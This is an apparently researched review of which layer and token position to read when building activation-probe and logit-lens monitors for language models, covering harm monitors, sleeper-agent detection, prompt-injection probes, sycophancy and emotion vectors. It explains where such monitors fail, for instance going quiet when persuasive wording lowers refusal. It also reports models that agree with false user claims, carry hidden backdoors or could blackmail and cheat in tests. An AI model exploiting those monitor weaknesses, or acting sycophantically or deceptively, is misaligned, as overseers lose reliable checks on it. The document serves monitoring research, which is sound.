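# Which layer of a language model to monitor when what it reads and what it will do differ

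## Layers, token positions and the difference between reading and acting

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of those numbers as input and estimates, for example, whether a request is dangerous or whether the reply will be a lie. Researchers first built probes to find out what information a network holds and where. Developers have since turned them into live safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they use about a million times less computation than monitors built from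 medium-sized language models. Anyone who builds such a monitor has to choose which layer of the model to read, and the right layer may depend on whether the monitor should respond to the text the model is reading or to what the model is about to do.

What a model reads and what it will do can differ in an ordinary conversation. A user writes that AI systems make them nervous and asks the assistant what it thinks. The reply is calm and opens by granting that this is a reasonable reaction. Suppose a probe for fear gives a high reading at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply starts. That reading could reflect the user's state or the tone of the coming answer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, ran into this ambiguity with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their first test prompts included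 one from a user with a burglar at the door and a dying phone, and the fear reading rose. But in most of those prompts the emotion in the message resembled the emotion expected in the reply, so it was unclear whose emotion the readings reflected. They then wrote eight more prompts, including the nervous user's, in which the two emotions differed, and the readings differed too.

### How information moves through a transformer

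Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers or more. Each layer then computes two corrections to that vector and adds them on. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly shortened, layer ℓ does this:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

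Here h_(ℓ−1) is the previous layer's output vector. Attn_ℓ is the output of the attention step, computed from h_(ℓ−1). MLP_ℓ is the output of a small feed-forward network (a multi-layer perceptron) whose input is h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ. The running total h is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

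This persistence matters for monitoring because a layer near the end of the model can still hold a clear record of what the user wrote, long after the model has finished using it, alongside the information that will produce the reply. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information. The architecture doesn't force the model to discard information about the input as it forms its output, so the two aren't necessarily divided between early and late layers.

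Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use layer depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the total. Layer 16 of 32 is at 50% depth, and layer 31 of 80, which McKenzie and colleagues read in Llama-3.3-70B, is at 39%.

A monitor reads from a particular token position as well as a particular layer. The residual stream holds one vector per token, so a 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model gives 6,400 vectors to choose from. The MLP processes each position separately, as Barez and colleagues set out, while attention reads from the current position and earlier ones. A causal mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, a step that *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) writes out for a single-block model. The vector at the word "nervous" is therefore the same whatever the user types next, so no probe at that position, at any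 layer, can reflect how the request ends.

Chat systems wrap the user's request in a fixed template, and Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, single out two positions that every template has. The last instruction token is the first position at which the model has read the whole request. The last template token is the final position before the reply begins, such as the colon after "Assistant". That colon is identical in every conversation, so before the first layer its vector carries no information about the request. Any such information that a probe finds there in later layers came from earlier positions through attention. The model computes its first reply token from this position's vector at the last layer, so the immediate decision has to be present there in some form. Only experiments can establish how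 much earlier the decision appears, in depth or in position.

### Perceived content, upcoming behaviour and the word "intent"

Perceived content is what the model represents about the text it has read, whether that text came from the user, a web page or the model's own earlier turns. Upcoming behaviour is what the model is about to output or do.

Many papers call the second of these "intent", but the word suggests that the model wants something, which no measurement of activations establishes. An experimenter can only check whether the model then did the thing, so "behavioural intent" is a safe term only if it means no more than that. Much of the literature also uses "intent" for the user's intent, which is perceived content. For instance, the probes in *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) decode what a speaker wants, and the paper finds that models represent this more reliably than they act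 on it.

Monitoring upcoming behaviour also requires choosing how far ahead to predict. A few tokens are often enough for a refusal, but an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) may be many steps away from the act of interest, and there is little evidence that activations can predict behaviour that far ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict up to eight tokens ahead from last-layer activations while a model reasoned step by step. For the next two tokens, the right token was among the five best guesses more than half of the time. Predictions further ahead succeeded only in tasks with a regular structure.

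How far ahead a model's activations carry information about its output depends on the task. In text from a formal grammar, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the activations before the output mostly concerned the next few tokens, but in path-finding problems they held more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first. Earlier work, reviewed in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), includes a probe that predicts GPT-2's output four tokens ahead, though only from some layers, and a chess network whose activations show good moves up to three half-moves in advance. *ParaScopes* (2025) points to cases of planning in rhymed verse. These spans are all much shorter than the twenty tool calls that might precede an agent's misdeed. When the agent reads the text that eventually leads to such an act, it may well have no readable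 plan for it yet, and a probe that responds then would be responding to content.

### Probes, directions and steering

The usual probe is linear. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the results. There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with an S-shaped function, then adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels of the training examples as well as possible. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, treat this, on the activations of one layer, as the baseline for the whole field. Difference of means needs no such fitting. One averages the vectors of the positive examples, averages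 those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

v = mean(h, positive) − mean(h, negative)

The direction v then replaces w. Logistic regression can use a small but reliable cue, while the difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups, wanted or not. If the frightened messages in the training set are also shorter, both methods may pick up shortness.

Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing layers because it requires no threshold, but it can overstate how well a monitor will perform at a low alarm rate. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. However, none of their probes caught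 more than 43% of the high-stakes cases in their test data when thresholds were set to flag 1% of the low-stakes ones.

A good score does not show that the model itself uses the information. Steering is a test of that. Researchers add the direction to the activations during a run,

h′ = h + αv

with α for the strength of the push, and watch whether the output changes. If it does so consistently, the direction has some causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn that a push can disturb several features at once, and that a direction from one kind of data may fail on another. There is a further catch when the question is content against behaviour. A change in how the model represents the text will usually change what it does, because the reply depends on the text. Push up "this user is frightened" and the reply may well turn soothing. So a steering effect, taken alone, does not make v a direction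 for behaviour.

### Why a sweep over layers cannot tell the two apart

The obvious way to choose a layer is to train a probe at every layer and pick the one where the probe is most accurate. McKenzie and colleagues chose a layer 39% of the way through the model in roughly this way, using cross-validation (repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on the rest). This was reasonable enough for them because their label, whether an interaction is high-stakes, is a property of the text.

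Probe accuracy can't distinguish two labels that coincide. Suppose the model refuses every harmful request in a dataset and answers every harmless one. "Harmful" and "about to refuse" then label every example the same way, so a probe trained to detect harm is identical to one trained to detect refusal. The accuracy curve over layers is also the same for both, so it can't show which of the two the probe is detecting at a given layer.

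Real data come uncomfortably close to this. Mishra and colleagues write the score of a harm monitor on a prompt x as a mixture,

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + ε

where J is a judgment of the request, P reflects the model's propensity to refuse it, and ε is noise. J and P draw on many of the same features of the request, so nobody can recover the weights a and b from the score. Well-aligned models refuse most plainly harmful requests, and on ordinary test data a monitor made of pure J and a monitor made of pure P would both look good. The difference emerges when a persuasive wording lowers the propensity to refuse. A score that consists mostly of P falls with it, and the monitor goes quiet just when the model is about to comply.

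A well-known success has the same ambiguity. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. The experimenters wrote short exchanges in which an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the model's mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers. The resulting direction picked out the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. But the trigger and the bad behaviour occur together in such a model, so we can't tell from the AUROC whether the direction responds to the trigger in the text or to the coming misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that triggered and untriggered prompts lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

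Fresh test data do not help if they share the coincidence, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Their probes scored near 1.0 at most layers, so they had to break the tie by choosing the layer closest to the middle of the model. They also cite a deception probe that responds to conversations about deception even when the model's answer is honest, which means it detects what the model reads rather than how it behaves.

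How accuracy changes across layers is a little informative. *They Infer What You Meant* deliberately gave two classes visibly different opening words, and accuracy was 1.00 at every layer, including layer 6. High accuracy from the earliest layers is therefore a warning that the probe may be using a surface cue. Accuracy that rises with depth is evidence against the crudest cues, but the probe could still be detecting either content or behaviour. More generally, *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

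### Divergence sets

A divergence set can separate the two signals. It consists of test examples in which perceived content and upcoming behaviour have different labels. For harm and refusal, these are the harmful requests that the model answers and the harmless ones that it refuses. Because the two labels are always opposite in this set, the AUROCs for content and behaviour add up to 1, so a layer that scores 0.9 for content scores 0.1 for behaviour. A result near 0.5 means that the probe carries neither signal or a blend of both. The set needs both kinds of disagreement. If it contained only harmful requests that the model answers, it would have only one class, and AUROC could not be computed.

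Such examples are rare in ordinary traffic, and researchers have obtained them in different ways. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote their own. Mishra and colleagues compared fifteen models and, for each pair, used the 115 to 317 prompts on which the two models disagreed. The request is then the same for both models while the behaviour differs, so a score that depended only on the request could not match both models' behaviour. They acknowledge that this test would miss any part of the plan that all the models share.

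Kale and Vishwanath built related matched cases. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injected text, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice into the attack's formatting. These pairs are excellent for testing whether a probe responds to the injected request or to its surroundings. They don't test whether the agent will obey, because the text is what varies within each pair. A divergence set separates content from behaviour, but its cases may also differ in some third way, for instance if the harmful requests that get an answer are also the politely worded ones. The most convincing designs would combine the two, using matched wording for cases whose content and behaviour labels disagree.

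### Two choices that experiments often change together

Layer and token position are separate choices, and changing either one alone can change the result. McKenzie and colleagues kept the layer fixed and varied only how the probe combined token positions. Probes that used only the last token did consistently badly, while those that used every token did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Tillman and Mossing also set layer and position separately. They saved activations from several evenly spaced layers, and at each layer they could use either the last token or the maximum over all tokens.

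Other designs vary layer and position together. One study that Barez and colleagues describe searched across both for the direction that best controls refusal. Such a search finds the best pair of layer and position, but it doesn't show how much of the pair's success is due to the layer. The same problem affects any comparison between a mid-depth reading at the end of the user's message and a late-layer reading at the colon. If the first follows content and the second follows behaviour, the reason may be depth, or it may be that the colon comes right before the reply. To isolate the effect of the layer, an experimenter has to fix the position and test every layer on the same divergence set, then repeat the test at the other position.

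## False examples and false opinions in the prompt, decoded layer by layer

The logit lens shows which word a model would produce if it were stopped at a given layer, which lets researchers compare layers at the same token position. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples or training. Researchers have since used it on prompts where wrongly labelled examples or a user's mistaken opinion pull the model away from the answer it would otherwise give. A model can read either one and still answer correctly, so what it reads and what it will do can differ.

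### Decoding a half-finished prediction

At the end of a run, a transformer turns the last layer's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same step to the vector from an earlier layer ℓ:

logits_ℓ = W_U · LN(h_ℓ)

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row of weights per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, using the formula at an earlier layer treats the remaining layers as adding nothing.

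One of nostalgebraist's test texts was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", but later layers settled on "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some middle layer the lens gives "oreceptor" a logit of 3 and "oregressive" a logit of 2. A softmax over those two gives "oreceptor" a probability of 73%. If later layers then subtract 1 from the first logit and add 2 to the second, the logits become 2 and 4, and "oregressive" has a probability of 88%.

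Another of the post's examples shows what the lens can miss. The prompt had the phrase "when people say plasma" near its start and ended with a second "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's ranking only in the very last layers. Until then, the model must have held some record of the word in a form that didn't decode as a prediction. nostalgebraist called the method a lens because it shows only some of what the activations contain.

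The plain lens also works badly on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the token the model had most recently read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased towards some words over others. Its discrepancy from the model's real output was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of another model, Pythia, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. One cause is that the lens treats the later layers' contribution as zero, but its average is not zero. Another is that the same feature may point in different directions at different depths, and W_U fits only the final layer's direction.

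Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

logits_ℓ = W_U · LN(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the decoded distribution p_ℓ resemble the model's final distribution p as closely as possible, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ p_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / p_ℓ(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. No human labels enter the training, so the tuned lens cannot pick up a labeller's idea of truth or harm. But it does have a target, which is the model's own next word.

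### Wrongly labelled examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) made the first well-known use of a lens on misleading prompts in *Overthinking the Truth*. Their prompts contained up to 40 short texts, each followed by a label such as a topic or sentiment, and then one more text for the model to label. In the false version, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every vegetable in a prompt might carry the label "sport". They tested eleven models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on fourteen classification datasets and a toy one.

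False examples misled the models. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 28 percentage points lower with 40 false examples than with 40 correct ones. It picked the swapped label about twice as often as it did without examples, so confusion alone doesn't explain the drop.

Under the logit lens, correct and false examples gave about the same accuracy in the early layers. Their accuracies then split, at nearly the same layers in a given model whatever the dataset. Halawi and colleagues call these the critical layers, and they mark the split where the accuracy gap reaches half its final size. GPT-J split between layers 13 and 14 of 28, just under 50% depth, on all but two datasets. Llama-2-7B split at layers 13 to 17 of 32 (41–53%). The split came earlier in Pythia-6.9B, at layer 9 of 32 (28%), and in an instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B, at layers 10 to 13 of 44 (23–30%). A rule of looking halfway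 through the layers would therefore have missed the split in two of these four models.

When the prompt contained false examples, accuracy fell after the critical layers, so stopping the model early gave better answers than letting it finish. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave higher accuracy than running the full model on all but one dataset, and stopping Llama-2-7B after layer 19 did so on all fourteen. Halawi and colleagues named this "overthinking".

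To find the parts responsible, they switched off either the attention or the MLPs in the late layers. In GPT-J, removing late attention raised accuracy on false prompts from 37.4% to 47.6%, almost exactly as much as removing the late layers altogether. Removing the late MLPs raised it only to 38.0%. On correct prompts, removing late attention lowered accuracy by only about one point. This is strong evidence that late attention is responsible in GPT-J, but the result doesn't generalise well. Removing late attention raised GPT2-XL's accuracy by four points and changed GPT-NeoX's from 45.2% to 44.4%, which is within the measurement error.

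They then identified a type of attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step, that they call a false induction head. When the model reaches "beet", such a head attends to the "sport" labels given to earlier vegetables and makes "sport" a more likely answer. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and had a negligible effect on correct prompts. Most of the gap remained, so other parts of the network must contribute to it.

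Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, give a reason to think that the false labels may play a part before the critical layer, even though the curves could suggest otherwise. They had four models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, infer a rule from examples, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, and corrupted one example so that it followed a different rule. This lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 at worst. When the corrupted example turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

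Jiao and colleagues then read the same kind of conflict with linear probes and the logit lens. The probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule, most distinctly in the early-to-middle layers. The logit lens gave both rules almost no probability until late in the network, where in one case the correct rule reached 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22. For the lens, they had to reword the task so that the model's next word would be the name of the rule, because otherwise the rule would not have appeared in the output vocabulary. The false example was therefore probably present as perceived content well before it showed up in a prediction, and the late split in the lens curves dates only its appearance in the prediction.

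### Layer-by-layer predictions as an alarm

Belrose and colleagues repeated the false-example experiment with the tuned lens on three models the plain lens didn't work on, and again found an earlier layer that did better than the final one. They reasoned that a manipulated prompt might produce an unusual sequence of predictions across the layers. To test this, they gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added line telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every answer at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to the sequences from normal prompts only.

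The better of the two detectors reached an AUROC of 1.00 on five of the nine tasks and scored between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. A much simpler method did about as well, scoring 1.00 on six tasks. It measured how far the middle layer's activations were from those of normal prompts, without decoding anything. The prediction trails were clearly better on only one task, the harder of two sets of school science questions, where they scored 0.81 and the simpler method scored 0.57.

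Detection worked best on the tasks where the attack was most effective. On four of the five tasks with perfect detection, the injected line cut accuracy to between 0% and 6.5%. On a science quiz where the model still got 62.6% right, the trail detectors scored at most 0.75, even with the plain lens. We would expect this if the trails reflect what the model is about to answer. However, the middle-layer method also did poorly on that quiz, so the task may have been harder for any detector. Every attacked prompt also contained extra text, so the experiment doesn't distinguish detecting an injection from detecting that the model obeyed it. Dedicated probes for injected instructions have the same problem.

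### A user's false opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in *When Truth Is Overridden* by putting a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before exam questions. The sentence always named a wrong option. Across seven models of similar size, an average of 63.7% of answers agreed with the user, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

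They applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Up to about layer 10, neither the right answer nor the user's stood out, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, the model moved towards the right answer if the prompt had no opinion and towards the user's answer if it had one. This differs from overthinking, where the model favours the right answer in its middle layers and then drops it. The misled model never formed that preference, at least when its layers are decoded into vocabulary.

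Lens readings are only correlational, so Wang and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts, copied the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed. Copying from the run without an opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the last one. The model computes its next token directly from that layer's output, so a swap there is close to swapping the answer itself and gives almost no information about where the change began. They chose layer 32 as the peak of a KL-divergence curve, but elsewhere they put that curve's peak near layer 23.

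Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not encode expertise has a related weakness. They infer this because users who claimed to be professors got hardly more agreement than self-described beginners, and because the activations for different levels of expertise overlapped at layer 32. But a property that makes no difference to the answer might not be detectable at the last layer, and it could still be readable at earlier layers or at the words where the user mentions the professorship.

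Two studies from 2026 patched Llama-3.1-8B one layer at a time. In *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026), three other language models argued for a wrong answer, and the prompt then stated that all three agreed. This changed 75.75% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B otherwise got right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) again used one user's opinion as the pressure. Both papers ended the prompt with an open bracket, so that the next token had to be the answer letter, and patched the vectors at that last position.

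Patching a clean vector into the last position at an early layer has no effect, because later layers still copy the opinion over from the user's message. The patch helps only once the opinion has reached the last position, because it then replaces a vector that the opinion has altered. The layer where patching begins to work is therefore roughly the layer where the opinion arrives.

| Study of Llama-3.1-8B | Pressure | Answer visible in the logit lens | Patching takes effect |
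|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | user's opinion | layers 16–19 (50–59%) | tried at layer 32 only |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | three agreeing models | layer 17 (53%) | from layer 14 (44%), nearly complete by 18 (56%) |
| Chen and colleagues | user's opinion | layer 17 (53%) | from about layer 12 (38%) |

The lens results agree closely. In both layer-by-layer studies, patching has an effect several layers before the lens shows anything, so in those layers the last position holds information about the opinion that the lens does not detect but that influences the answer.

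That earlier signal could be the user's opinion, still only perceived content, or an early form of the answer. As a control, Chen and colleagues swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, so that a model following the content would also change its answer from D to B, but for a legitimate reason. Patching between these runs had no effect before layer 17, so the layer 12 signal in the opinion runs is not a general signal that the model is about to answer B.

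The attention heads fit this reading. A group of heads before layer 17 mattered only when the user gave an opinion, and probes on their output could decode the user's answer but not the correct one. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered with or without an opinion, and their output reflected whichever answer the model then gave. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it, so they weren't copying letters. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions, although in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B the signal was spread over more heads.

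Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave way to the user, so the user's answer and the model's answer were always the same letter in the opinion runs. A further test could fill this gap by using cases where the user says B and the model still answers D. If the early heads carry B there too, they carry what the model read in the prompt, and if they don't, they carry something closer to a decision to agree.

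Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe to read the correct answer letter on prompts without pressure, where the model's answer was almost always correct, and then applied it unchanged to prompts with pressure. At the last layer, it found the correct letter only 18.75% of the time when the arguments came from three named peers, and 1.5% when the same arguments appeared as the model's own earlier turns. Guessing would give 25%. Although the probe was trained to find the correct answer, at that layer it had mostly learned to read the answer the model was going to give.

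In their lens results, a blunt assertion by a single user changed 44% of answers, yet there was no layer at which the wrong answer overtook the right one. Of their twelve main conditions, only the six in which more than half of the answers changed had such a layer. This is probably because the curves are averaged over questions. If the model still answers most questions correctly, the mean curve also favors the right answer and hides the many cases in which the wrong answer wins. A monitor has to judge individual cases, so published curves averaged this way can understate what is happening in a substantial minority of them.

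### Whether the truth comes first

If a model decodes to a right answer in the middle layers and a wrong one at the end, as Halawi and colleagues describe, a developer could flag any case where the two disagree. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used the logit lens to look for this pattern in sycophancy. Pandey compared trials in which the model agreed with a user's false statement to trials in which it objected. Because the user said something false in both groups, the difference between them tracks the model's upcoming behaviour rather than the type of content.

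In Gemma-2-2B the difference peaked at 73% depth and had shrunk by more than half at the last layer. In Mistral-7B it peaked at 94% depth, and in Llama-3.1-70B it was largest at the last layer, with no earlier peak. Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a correct answer that later layers override, and thinks the override becomes more diffuse in larger models. But a peak at 73% depth shows only that the two groups of trials differ most there. That could happen because the model favours agreement especially strongly at that depth in the sycophantic trials, even if it never favoured the correct answer in them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the plain lens results give a developer no reason to read this behaviour at any layer but the last.

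Models that reason in writing before they answer raise a different problem, because the first token of the reply is not the answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the logits of the answer the model gave without a hint and the answer the user suggested. At the first output token, Qwen2.5-7B showed no preference between the two in the early and middle layers. With a hint in the prompt, its last layer leaned towards the suggested answer.

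The preference that the lens showed before the reply was a poor guide to the eventual answer when the model reasoned first. With each written argument cut into ten parts and the lens read at every cut, the preference moved as the text went on, sometimes away from the user's answer and sometimes towards it. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right without a hint, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time when it answered directly and 8% of the time when it reasoned first. A lens reading at the colon before the reply therefore shows which next token is likely, and it has to be repeated during the reasoning to be much use for predicting the conclusion.

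### Why a lens leans towards behaviour

These results follow from how lenses work. The plain lens translates every vector into candidate next words, so "the user believes B" can only appear as a tendency to say "B". In Pandey's work, for example, one direction in Gemma-2-2B separates false statements from true ones, which is a difference in content. Decoding that direction through the unembedding matrix gives "neither", "none" and "nothing" at one end and "yup", "agreed" and "yes" at the other. Those words could describe a claim the model has read or a reply it is about to give, and the decoding doesn't show which. Researchers who use the logit lens to label sparse features (directions that a separate network extracts from the activations) face the same ambiguity.

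With the tuned lens the tilt towards behaviour is explicit in the training objective. If the decoder could take any form, the KL divergence would be smallest, on average over the training text, when

p_ℓ(v) = E[ p(v) | h_ℓ ]

that is, when the decoded probability of each word equals the average of the model's final probabilities over all the contexts that produce the vector h_ℓ. The actual correction, a matrix and a constant, only approximates this. But the formula shows what such a lens aims at. A fact about the prompt that leaves the expected next word unchanged also leaves the ideal reading unchanged, however plainly the vector records it. A user's claimed professorship, if the model ignores it, would be invisible at every layer.

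A tuned lens can also decode content that the model has read but not begun to act on, as long as that content helps predict the next word. This makes early readings hard to interpret. If the last position holds the user's opinion "B" at layer 12, and people's stated opinions tend to predict what comes next in ordinary text, the lens might decode "B" there. That forecast would often be correct, but it would not show that the model had reached an answer by layer 12.

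For monitoring, a lens is most dependable in the late layers and for behaviour that the next token reveals, such as an answer letter. It is also least needed there, because the model is about to print that token anyway. Comparing layers, as Belrose and colleagues did, is a more promising use, though a simple distance measure at the middle layer has so far been a strong competitor.

### Decoding activations into sentences

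A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is not limited to single next words. It trains two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation vector from the monitored model and writes an English explanation of it. The reconstructor sees only that explanation and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original. The explanation could in principle include both a user's false belief and the fact that the model will agree with it, and the training objective does not favour the next token over the content of the prompt.

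Such explanations may not be accurate enough to separate the two. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one released pair in two ways, using the pair's own reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. In the easier test, the reconstructor had to pick an activation's own explanation over explanations from other conversations, and it succeeded in all 320 comparisons. In the harder test, the competing explanation was the same text with a single claim made false. The reconstructor picked the true version 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

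Denamganaï attributes this to the training, which doesn't require an explanation to rule out similar but false ones. A vector's overall direction may depend mostly on the topic and style of a conversation, and very little on whether the user said B or D. A verbaliser could then get that detail wrong and still earn nearly full reward. Denamganaï proposes adding false explanations like these to the training objective, which would penalise such errors directly.

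The test was also lenient in a way that matters for monitoring. It covered only claims about perceived content, which anyone could check against the conversation, and it took the verbaliser's own explanation as the true one. Claims about what the model plans to do remain untested because nobody has an independent record of a plan to compare them with. A claim about upcoming behaviour, such as "the model is about to agree with the user", could still be scored against the reply, using both cases where the model agrees and cases where it doesn't.

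## Emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the user's words to the planned reply

The emotion in a user's message and the emotion in the model's reply can differ in many more ways than two answer letters can. A furious customer usually gets a calm reply, and a cheerful account of something dangerous may get an alarmed one. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how much the two emotions differ in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tracked emotion readings through the layers. They also steered the model with the vectors they used for those readings, including in tests where it could blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task.

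### Vectors from 205,200 stories

They had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, using emotion words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". It wrote twelve stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a vector for anger could not simply respond to the word "angry". At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion e, written v_e, is the mean for that emotion's stories minus the mean across all the emotions.

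To reduce differences that have nothing to do with emotion, they ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They kept enough of these, p_1 to p_K, to explain half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector:

v_e′ = v_e − Σ_k (v_e · p_k) p_k

Cleaning removes the vector's components along the main directions in which neutral text varies. This made the readings less noisy from token to token, although the uncleaned vectors gave the same qualitative results.

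Most of the paper's readings come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The paper does not give the number of layers in Sonnet 4.5, so its terms "early", "middle" and "late" do not correspond to exact percentages of depth.

### The user's emotion and the reply's

Sofroniew and colleagues used eight mismatched prompts, including one from a user fired after fifteen years, one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and one about the discovery that honey never spoils. They took two readings in each conversation, one at the full stop near the end of the user's message and one at the last template token. The two readings hardly correlated across conversations (r = 0.11). The "loving" reading rose between the two positions in all eight conversations, whatever the user felt.

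They then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the last template token predicted these averages better (r = 0.87) than readings at the user's full stop (r = 0.59). All the readings came from the same layer, so token position alone can change whose emotion a vector reflects.

These figures come from eight prompts. Each prompt gives readings for many emotions, so the scatter plot has many points, but they aren't independent because they come from the same eight conversations and readings for "afraid" and "scared" move together. The 0.11 correlation probably comes from a different selection of emotions than the other two. If all three came from one set of points, the two earlier readings would together predict the reply's readings almost perfectly, which is implausible.

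The first position also has a problem. All eight messages end with "What do you think?", and the first reading is taken at the full stop before that question, so it can't reflect the question. A reading at the question mark would show how much of the change happens before the template begins.

Sofroniew and colleagues also used the same vectors to measure the reply's emotion. Human ratings of the text would have been an independent check. If a vector picks up something besides emotion that lasts from the colon into the next 20 tokens, the 0.87 figure will be higher as a result.

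### Two speakers at the same layer

The two emotions can also be separated without moving to a different token. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They then built separate vectors for each party's emotion during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns. The vector for the assistant's anger while the assistant speaks was very similar to the one for the human's anger while the human speaks. But vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to vectors for the other speaker's. The results were much the same when the researchers renamed the parties Person 1 and Person 2, so these directions seem to depend on who is speaking rather than on who is the user or the assistant.

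The story vectors resemble the current-speaker vectors, which would explain why they switch from the user's emotion to the reply's at the colon. A developer who wants to know the user's emotion could instead try an other-speaker vector at the same token and layer.

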